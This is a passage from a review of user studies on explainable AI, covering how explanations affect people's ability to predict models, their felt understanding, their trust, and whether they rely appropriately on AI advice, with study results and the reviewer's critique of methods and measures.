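Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid these problems. Participants had to answer every question. The model was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half, so knowing the correct label did not help participants predict the model's output. The test cases were different from the explained cases, and the researchers measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. The 32 participants, undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses about two models.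 One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from the same kind of records that Ribeiro's team had used.

In the test with new cases, called forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's output and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same test cases again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the test with altered cases, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. In the second round, they could also see the explanation of the original output while predicting.

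The study tested anchors, LIME's feature scores, prototypes, and a series of small edits that moves an input across the decision boundary. A fifth condition combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for reviews and income each combine both tests, and the columns for new and altered cases each combine both models.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New cases | Altered cases |
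|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits across the boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: feature scores for income (p = .014) and prototypes for altered cases (p = .032). Even these may be due to chance, since 20 comparisons at a threshold of .05 would on average produce one significant result if no explanation had any effect. The prototype result is also harder to interpret because the prototype method is itself a model, so these participants were presumably predicting a different system from everyone else. But the 95% confidence intervals extend about 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the study could easily have missed a gain of five points.

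In the last two columns, accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points across the five conditions on new cases, where people could not see the explanations, and by 6.1 points on altered cases, where they could. Hase and Bansal suspect that explanations may help only when people see them next to the input, and some participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned. The comparison fits the suspicion that people use explanations without learning much from them, but it is not conclusive because the two tests also differ in other ways.

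Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations alone, but no group went through both rounds without explanations. People may do better the second time because they have had longer to study the examples. If so, the true effects of the explanations are even smaller.

One of the altered reviews shows how an accurate rule can fail to help. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor for that output was the word "bittersweet". The edited version had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes, and the model classed it as negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave people no information about the new output. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

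Altered cases generally seem to be a harder test than new ones. Before seeing any explanation, participants were right about 70% of the time on new cases and 63% on altered ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Warren and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people also did worse on questions about changes than on plain predictions. In one of those studies, people took longer on the questions about changes and found them more difficult.

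### Counterfactuals and causes

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues compared two ways of explaining the same decision. Their 127 volunteers used an invented app, SafeLimit, that predicts whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app considers the units drunk, the person's weight and sex, how long they drank and whether their stomach is full. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The causal explanation would be that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. In a control condition, the app stated only that he was over the limit.

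During training, participants judged whether each person was over the limit, then saw the correct answer with the explanation. During testing, they judged new people without feedback or explanations. Any difference between the conditions therefore had to come from what participants remembered.

Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate predictions than plain descriptions did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. The researchers had expected counterfactuals to do better than causal explanations because a counterfactual makes people think about two possibilities and a cause only about one. So people can learn something lasting from explanations of single decisions, although the insulin experiment and the new cases in Hase and Bansal's study might suggest otherwise. Perhaps the effect was easier to detect because the sample was larger than the insulin experiment's 45 people,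 or because feedback on each judgement made people pay more attention to the explanations.

People also understood explanations about categories, such as sex or a full stomach, more readily than explanations about quantities, such as weight or units. This may help explain the insulin result, in which the rules were mostly about quantities. SafeLimit was also difficult because participants had no single threshold to learn. The number of units that puts a person over the limit depends on all the other inputs, so "3 instead of 5" is true of John but may be false of somebody lighter.

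SafeLimit uses a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol, so participants who learned how the app decides also learned something about alcohol, and those who already knew about alcohol could predict the app's decisions. In *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains*, Celar and Byrne (2023) separated knowledge of the system from knowledge of the subject by having participants either predict the system's decisions or make their own. They ran four experiments with 731 people, on drink-driving and chemical safety. Counterfactuals again did no better than causal explanations when participants predicted the system, but they improved accuracy more when participants made their own decisions.

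People made better decisions of their own but did not predict the system any better, so the advantage could not have carried over from prediction. This fits poorly with the theory behind the insulin experiments, in which explanations improve decisions by improving people's understanding of the system. Researchers who measure only predictions can also miss a benefit that matters more to the user. It is unclear why the wording made a difference in one task and not in the other. A counterfactual contains an example of a case with the opposite answer, which may be more useful to someone working out the answer for themselves.

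### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a system notice when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Participants got a version with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either the formula or only its output. All four groups got the same apartments with the same facts, and the model's price was the same for everyone except on one unusual apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

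In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups (p < .001). This is unsurprising, since they could calculate the output from the formula on the screen. With eight features, seeing the formula did not help. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the group that saw the long formula predicted the model's output less well than every other group, including people who saw no formula. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar effect of length in a study of 1,000 people. The more operations a model needed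 to reach its output, the less accurately participants could work out that output or say how it would change with the input.

Some evidence suggests that people also learned the short formula rather than just reading it off. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the amounts, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were using them in their own estimates.

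To test whether people noticed the model's mistakes, the researchers ended the experiment with two unusual apartments. One, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its price by $700,000, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than those who saw only its output (p = .003). The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

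The other odd apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It was a real apartment, so the researchers knew what it had sold for. The distance between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ significantly between those who saw a formula and those who saw only the output. But people who saw a formula gave less accurate estimates of the selling price in both experiments (p < .001 and p = .008). People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

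The formula may have made people correct the model's errors less by anchoring their own estimates to the model's high price, which they had just worked out themselves. Or the numbers may have taken up so much attention that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Both explanations fit the third experiment, in which participants priced all the apartments before seeing the model and this effect disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Those who saw the formula still corrected the errors less, so anchoring on their own guess cannot be the whole reason.

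Some participants in the fourth experiment were also shown a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. People had needed help noticing the problem, and the formula didn't help them do that, even though it was complete and accurate. Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom could in principle work out why its price for a three-bathroom apartment is too high, but they would still have to look at the apartment and ask whether the price makes sense.

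In this task, people could use their own knowledge of housing to catch the errors. Participants in the second insulin experiment had to learn from feedback where the adviser went wrong, which is harder. Being able to predict the system would presumably help them even less.

### Mixed results across studies

These disagreements are typical of the field. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies, 25 of which measured understanding through behaviour, and found that explanations had mixed effects on these measures. Some of this variation must come from the tests, which differ in whether participants could decline to answer, see the explanation or succeed by knowing the subject. Each of these choices can change the apparent effect of the same explanation.

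Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse data and still found conflicting results about which explanations help. They blame these conflicts on poor descriptions of the tasks, studies without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. Their review also covers outcomes other than understanding, such as trust and mental workload, so it is only indirect evidence about the four tests.

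The participants in these experiments were students, online workers and other volunteers. Most had no professional knowledge of the task, so the results may not hold for a system's intended users. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field rely less on explanations of single decisions, because they can often decide from the raw data, and are more interested in how the system works overall. An intensive-care nurse might therefore learn less than a student from a rule about one patient, but might be much quicker to notice that the advice for that patient is wrong.

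## Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a system is much easier than testing them, which requires new cases, correct answers and time. Of the 97 user studies in the survey by Rong and colleagues, 22 recorded how well people thought they understood a system, and only nine of those also tested their understanding. The survey found that explanations raise people's ratings of their own understanding more reliably than they improve test results.

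### What the ratings measure

Questionnaires often measure satisfaction and trust as well as felt understanding. Satisfaction is how good people find a system's explanations, such as whether they find them complete, sufficient or useful. Self-reported trust is how much people say they believe the system or would rely on it. Researchers usually measure all three by asking people to rate their agreement with statements on a five- or seven-point scale. The items below come from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, and Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*.

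| Measure | Typical item |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." |
| Satisfaction | "The scope and content of the algorithm explanations were just right." |
| Trust | "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." |
| Helpfulness | "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content." |
| Mental demand | "How mentally demanding was understanding how this AI makes decisions?" |

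These items record opinions, and they are the right tool for that because only the user knows whether an explanation felt clear or tiring. Opinions matter because someone who dislikes an adviser may stop using it, however good it is. People may use the rating scale differently, but if researchers assign them to groups at random, a clear difference between the groups is evidence that the explanation changed how people felt, though not that they learned anything. People who agree with the first item are judging their own knowledge, and they can be wrong, as the near-zero correlation in the insulin study suggests.

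### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard experiment. People rate their understanding of several devices from 1 to 7, write down how one of them works in as much detail as they can, and then rate their understanding of that device again. The second rating is usually lower. According to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately.

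*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for people's overconfidence in their understanding. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. If they can name the parts of a device, they assume they know how the parts work together. They also have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, whereas someone trying to name a capital city knows what an answer looks like. Finally, they rarely have to explain complicated things, so they have little chance to discover that they can't.

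But a lower second rating can have other causes. People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer such questions, even if nothing happens between the two ratings. Meyers and colleagues found in three experiments that trying to explain one thing made people less sure of unrelated things. For example, after trying to explain how a zip works, participants said they knew less about how snow forms. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap.

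Chromik and colleagues suspected that feature scores would produce the same illusion. The scores show which way each factor pushed one prediction, and a reader may mistake this for a full account of how the model works. In a complex model, though, the effect of one factor often depends on the others. To test this, they had people play private lenders on a fictional website. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a real model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction from a starting value of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered it by 7 percentage points. Participants could also view other requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted.

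Forty people did this in a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding repeatedly on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant that they could name the features the model used, 4 that they knew which features mattered more than others, and 7 that they knew the effect of each value and how the features interacted. The average ratings were:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
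|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made people in the online group feel they understood more (p < .01), but by the end both groups rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations (p < .001). The online group's final rating was also lower than its rating before seeing any explanation.

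The test results justified the lower ratings. In six questions, participants chose the model's prediction from five ranges, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Someone guessing would average about 1.9 of the eight right (6/5 + 2/3). Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85 and those online 2.66, both less than one question better than guessing.

The groups differed in when they lost confidence. The moderated group spent 11 minutes on average writing their explanations and lowered their ratings afterwards, as people do in the standard experiment. The online group spent less than seven minutes and hardly changed their ratings until they saw their test results, when two thirds lowered them. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a system to oneself corrects false confidence only in people who are willing to make the effort. Taking the test did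 not significantly lower ratings in either group, so people apparently couldn't tell while answering how badly they were doing.

The study doesn't show whether the feature scores were responsible. No group went through the whole procedure without explanations, and the online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions. Some of the decline may also be the usual drop from a high first rating. Still, people clearly overrated their understanding right after reading the explanations, which is when many studies collect ratings.

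### Explanations without content

People may feel informed even by an explanation that contains almost no information. Eiband and colleagues took the idea from an experiment by Langer and others, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher said only that they had to make copies.

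Eiband's team tried something similar with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app nevertheless recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations. A second group got real ones, for example that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height to calculate a minimum calorie intake and other figures for her plan. The third group got empty explanations, such as a request to enter these details "because the algorithm takes them into account".

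| Number of participants, out of 10, who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers only described these results, because the groups were so small. Even so, the difference in trust between no explanation and an empty one would be unlikely to arise by chance (an exact test gives p = .005). The difference in salads could more easily be chance (p = .09). It may also have a simpler cause. One of the supposedly empty explanations included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which the group without explanations presumably never read, and some participants mentioned this promise when they explained their choice.

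Bad explanations can also make people trust a system less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of predictions about whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the system with these explanations than with none. Perhaps people accept an empty explanation when they can't check it, as with a calorie calculation, but trust the system less when they can compare a poor explanation with a picture or a song they know.

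Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies include a group that gets empty explanations. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether ratings rose because of what the explanation said or just because people received one. The control group in the insulin study got no explanation, so some of the felt understanding in the rule group could have come from simply being given a reason.

### Examples in a drawing game

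An informative explanation may earn lower ratings than a less informative one if it reveals something unflattering. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what people draw. Normative examples are typical drawings of the intended object, while comparative examples are drawings of other things that resemble the user's sketch. Someone whose avocado went unrecognised might see either a few typical avocados or some pears that look like their drawing.

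When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and also thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of it. The researchers suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. A player who sees that the network confuses avocados with pears has learned where it goes wrong. That knowledge would be valuable if the system were giving advice, but a designer who relied on ratings of capability might remove the examples that provide it.

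Examples can also make mistakes look more reasonable. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that participants judged a classifier's errors to be more correct when they also saw similar cases.

### Predicting the system and judging the plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether ratings and proxy tasks lead researchers to the right choice between two explanations. They used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated system that classified each plate by whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation was four photographs of plates that the system identified as similar. The other was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers treat the list as a rule because the reader applies general knowledge about ingredients to the plate, but it isn't an if-then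 statement and contains no threshold.

Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake. In one case, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of similar plates made the confusion visible. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets.

In the first experiment, participants did a proxy task, in which they saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the system would decide. In the second, they made the decision themselves, without seeing the true fat content. Everyone who received explanations saw examples for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half, in random order. All participants were online workers. The first analysis included 183 of them and the second included 102, of whom 18 worked without the system, 19 got its advice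 without explanations and 65 got its advice with explanations.

The table compares the two kinds of explanation. Trust is an average on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Result | Predicting the system | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with examples | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Explanation that more people trusted | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
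| Correct answers when the system was wrong, examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the system was wrong, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred examples when they had to predict the system, and ingredient lists when they had to decide for themselves. The differences in trust were significant in both experiments (p = .02 and p = .01). In the second experiment, 68% also found the system more helpful with ingredient lists, but people caught more of the system's errors with examples (p = .01). Ratings of felt understanding did not reflect this advantage, since they did not differ between the two kinds of explanation (p = .51). The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

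The gain in caught errors was small in absolute terms. Each participant saw three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, and rejected about 1.9 of them with examples and 1.4 with ingredient lists. When the advice was right, people decided correctly 81% of the time with ingredient lists and 78% with examples, a difference that was not significant. Overall, that works out to an average of 8.9 correct decisions out of 12 with examples and 8.7 with lists.

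Taken together, the two kinds of explanation did better than plain advice. People decided correctly 46% of the time without the system, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. The advice clearly helped, although 46% is no better than chance, so these people had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the system's advice. The benefit of the explanations is less certain than the published p value of .02 suggests. The test seems to have treated the 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person, and only 19 of those people got no explanations. Even with explanations, people did no better than the system would have done alone.

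### The case against proxy tasks and ratings

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort. People avoid thinking hard if they can, even about important decisions. In a proxy task they can't avoid it, because they need the explanation to answer the question. In the first experiment, 61% of participants said the ingredient lists required more thinking, which fits the overall preference for the examples. When people make the decision themselves, they can skip the explanation and take the advice. The researchers suspect that many did this with the lists, and that the lists may also have made the system look more competent because they seemed to require more thought. If the effect of an explanation depends on how closely people read it, a task that forces them to read it may give the wrong result for situations where they can skip it.

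Ratings are also unlikely to show whether an explanation misled people, because someone who accepts wrong advice usually doesn't know it was wrong. People can only rate what they noticed, such as whether the explanation was quick to read or sounded expert.

A smaller study by the same team gives some support to the idea that attention matters. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Ten found the examples easier to understand and eight preferred them, as in the proxy task. The researchers think that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. But eight out of eleven could easily be chance, and graduate students may differ from online workers in other ways. Participants also tended to accept wrong advice more often with examples, which does not fit well with the main finding about errors.

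Another possible reason for the reversal is that participants knew the true fat content of each plate in the first experiment but not in the second. An ingredient list is of little use to someone who already knows the answer. People in the second experiment may have preferred the lists because they learned something about the food from them, however closely they read them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hide the fat content in the proxy task as well. Under either explanation, the proxy task failed to predict which explanations people would prefer in the second experiment.

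The proxy task was also misleading in fewer ways than the paper's title suggests. People predicted the system equally well with rules and examples (64%), and overall accuracy in the second experiment did not differ significantly between the two either. The proxy task failed to reveal only the difference in how many errors people caught. A designer who relied on the preferences from the proxy task would have chosen examples, which were better for catching errors. The people who made the actual decisions preferred rules.

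Whether those preferences were a mistake depends on how often the system is wrong. Write p for the share of advice that is right. With the averages from the second experiment, the share of correct decisions would be

Examples: 0.78p + 0.63(1 − p)

Ingredient lists: 0.81p + 0.48(1 − p)

Lists and examples lead to equally many correct decisions when p = 0.15/0.18, or about 83%. Examples do better if the system is less accurate than that, and lists do better if it is more accurate. This calculation is rough, because the three-point difference for right advice may be chance and people would probably behave differently with a better system. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, examples remain the better choice well above 83%.

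Buçinca and colleagues compared only two explanations, so their experiments show that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but not how often they do. Finding that out would require testing many explanations on both a proxy task and the corresponding decision, then checking whether the rankings agree. The experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team and of Celar and Byrne suggest that the problem extends beyond tasks about food, because there too the effect on people's predictions was a poor guide to the effect on their decisions.

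Even the second experiment differed from real use. The system was simulated, its errors came at fixed points in the sequence, and online workers spent about ten minutes answering questions about photographs of food they would not eat. The researchers classed this as the actual task because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition adviser. A dietitian planning meals for a patient would know more about food and have more reason to read the explanation, so might show less of the effort-saving behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues regard ratings as a useful complement to measures of performance, and they accept that realistic experiments are expensive.

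### When satisfaction is the goal

In some uses, an explanation is partly meant to earn a good rating, because a patient who finds a correct diagnosis unconvincing may ignore the treatment. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, had 80 students play patients who consulted a simulated system, MediBot, over six imaginary weeks. MediBot's first diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, was wrong but reasonable, since it was the most likely cause of their symptoms on the evidence available. When the treatment failed, MediBot ordered more tests and found coeliac disease.

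One group got a single-decision explanation every week, with a chart of how likely each disease was. Another got a whole-system explanation at the start, a tutorial on how MediBot starts from the most likely diagnosis and may have to revise it. A control group got no explanation. The weekly explanations raised satisfaction mainly around the time when the diagnosis changed. The tutorial made no detectable difference to satisfaction, although it had warned people that the diagnosis could change. At the end, however, both groups with explanations agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood MediBot's method of elimination, so measuring only satisfaction would have missed the tutorial's effect.

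Patients' satisfaction with MediBot in the difficult weeks may matter a great deal, because a patient who gives up on it in week four will not take the test that finds the coeliac disease. But the students had no symptoms and took part for course credit, so their ratings are weak evidence about whether real patients would keep using it.

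## Telling persuasion from justified reliance

Patients who like an adviser may follow it more often, which helps them only if its advice is right. An explanation can increase following by helping people recognise right advice, or by making all advice more convincing. To separate the two, researchers have to keep apart four things that are easily confused:

| Term | What it is | How researchers measure it |
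|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the belief that the adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain | Ask people |
| Following | A behaviour: deciding as the system advises | Count the decisions that match the advice |
| Persuasive power | The difference in following that an explanation causes | Compare randomly assigned groups with and without the explanation |
| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | Count the matches with wrong advice |

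People can follow advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. A customer may also trust the adviser in general but reject one suggestion. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on a system correlated at .425 with how often they followed its advice. The scores therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

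### Right advice and a bad reason

Suppose the insulin adviser rightly recommends a lower dose because the patient plans to exercise. One person follows the advice because they know that exercise lowers blood glucose. Another follows it because the explanation looks professional. Both decisions count as appropriate reliance, and both people acted the same way at that meal. The difference appears only when the advice is wrong and the second person follows it anyway. A study therefore needs a fair number of wrong recommendations, even if the real system seldom makes mistakes.

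People may have little reason to examine an explanation when they already agree with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across a similar lack of scrutiny by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the incorrect answer. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

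In all of those cases, the system had agreed with the participant's first choice. Some people may have read the instruction and been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong. But participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the system agreed with them as when it didn't, so many probably hadn't read the explanation closely.

### What a final answer hides

Now suppose a patient has already wrongly decided on a higher dose. The system also advises a higher dose, and the patient takes it. A count of final decisions records this as over-reliance, although the patient would have made the same mistake alone. Similarly, when the advice is right, a correct final answer may mean that the advice corrected a mistake or that the person already knew the answer.

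Researchers can test whether advice changed a person's mind by asking for an answer before they show the advice and again afterwards. This procedure comes from older research on human advisers, where the person who decides is called the "judge". If the first answer differs from the advice and the final answer matches it, the advice probably changed the person's mind. If the first answer already agrees with the advice, researchers can learn little about influence from the final answer, so Schemmer and colleagues leave those trials out.

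A randomised study that records only people's final answers can still measure an explanation's average effect on how often they follow the AI's advice, but not how many mistakes the advice corrected and how many it caused.

### Two rates from thirty trials

Schemmer and colleagues measure these two effects separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct when they get right advice:

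Relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people keep when they get wrong advice:

Relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on both. In an invented example, a system recommends one of two possible doses for each of 30 meals and is right about 20 of them. Two people give the same first answers, but only one sees explanations. Neither changes an answer that the system agrees with.

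| First answer and advice | Meals | Right in the end, no explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Answer wrong, advice right | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Answer right, advice wrong | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 21 |

Relative AI reliance is 5/8 (62.5%) for the person without explanations and 7/8 (87.5%) for the person with them. Relative self-reliance is 4/6 (67%) for the person without explanations and 2/6 (33%) for the person with them. The explanations led to two more corrected mistakes and two new ones, so accuracy did not change. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

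Final answers alone would also exaggerate the influence of wrong advice. The person without explanations ended up agreeing with 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, but had already made the same mistake in 4 of those cases, so the advice misled them in only 2.

Schemmer and colleagues set a higher standard, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. To beat the system, people must save more decisions by resisting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. In the example, the person without explanations saves four decisions and loses three, and so gets 21 right against the system's 20. The person with explanations saves two and loses one, and also gets 21 right.

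### Measuring influence with odds

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, use the same patterns of answers but compare odds. The odds of an outcome are the number of trials in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. With the formulas as Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) give them in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, let N be the number of trials, and let:

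- a be the wrong first answers that people keep despite right advice
- b be the wrong first answers that people correct
- c be the right first answers that people give up for wrong advice
- d be the right first answers that people keep

The two measures are then

Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [a/(N − a)] / [b/(N − b)]

Automation bias = [c/(N − c)] / [d/(N − d)]

Lower is better for both measures. For the person without explanations, a = 3, b = 5, c = 2 and d = 4, so aversion is (3/27)/(5/25) = 0.56 and automation bias is (2/28)/(4/26) = 0.46. With explanations, aversion falls to 0.11 and automation bias rises to 2.15. An automation bias above 1 means the person gave up more right answers than they kept, which is equivalent to a relative self-reliance below 50%.

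The percentages are easier to interpret than the odds ratios, which exaggerate differences near the extremes. Automation bias is also undefined if a person keeps none of their right answers. Because N includes every trial, the ratios change with the number of trials on which the person and the system agree. Adding 30 such trials to the example would lower the second person's automation bias from 2.15 to 2.07, even though their responses to disagreement were the same.

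Cabitza and colleagues applied their measures to four medical case studies. Casolin and colleagues report that AI support drew people away from right answers more when it included explanations. The evidence was mixed on whether support with explanations also corrected more mistakes.

### What asking first may change

Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the case before they see the advice, but they may then defend that answer. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to switch. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) also found that people reading MRI scans tended to stick to their first judgement, which limited how much they could benefit from the AI.

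Spillner and colleagues cite three earlier experiments on this question. In one by Fogliato and others, people who answered first agreed with the system less often than people who saw its advice at once. In another, by Green and Chen, answering first improved the decisions. In the third, by Buçinca and others, designs that forced people to think, including answering first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked these designs less.

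Having people answer before they see the advice may therefore make them seem harder to persuade than they would be in ordinary use. This need not bias a comparison between people who get explanations and people who don't, if both groups answer first, but the effect may differ in size when people see the advice immediately. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using data from people who worked without advice to estimate what each person's first answer would have been. This avoids interrupting people for a first answer, but the estimate may be wrong for any particular person.

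Most researchers who measure appropriate reliance accept the drawback. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured it through behaviour, 20 of which used a multi-step procedure. Attempts to improve reliance, with explanations or by other means, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### When the person and the system are equally good

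In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

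Everyone who had the system's help saw its advice and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short argument written by an expert for logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every decision whether it was right.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the system's advice and confidence, which was better than the system's own 84%. Also highlighting the words that supported the advice did not improve accuracy further (88%, p = .24). None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy further on any of the tasks.

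For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, as in the invented example. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct.

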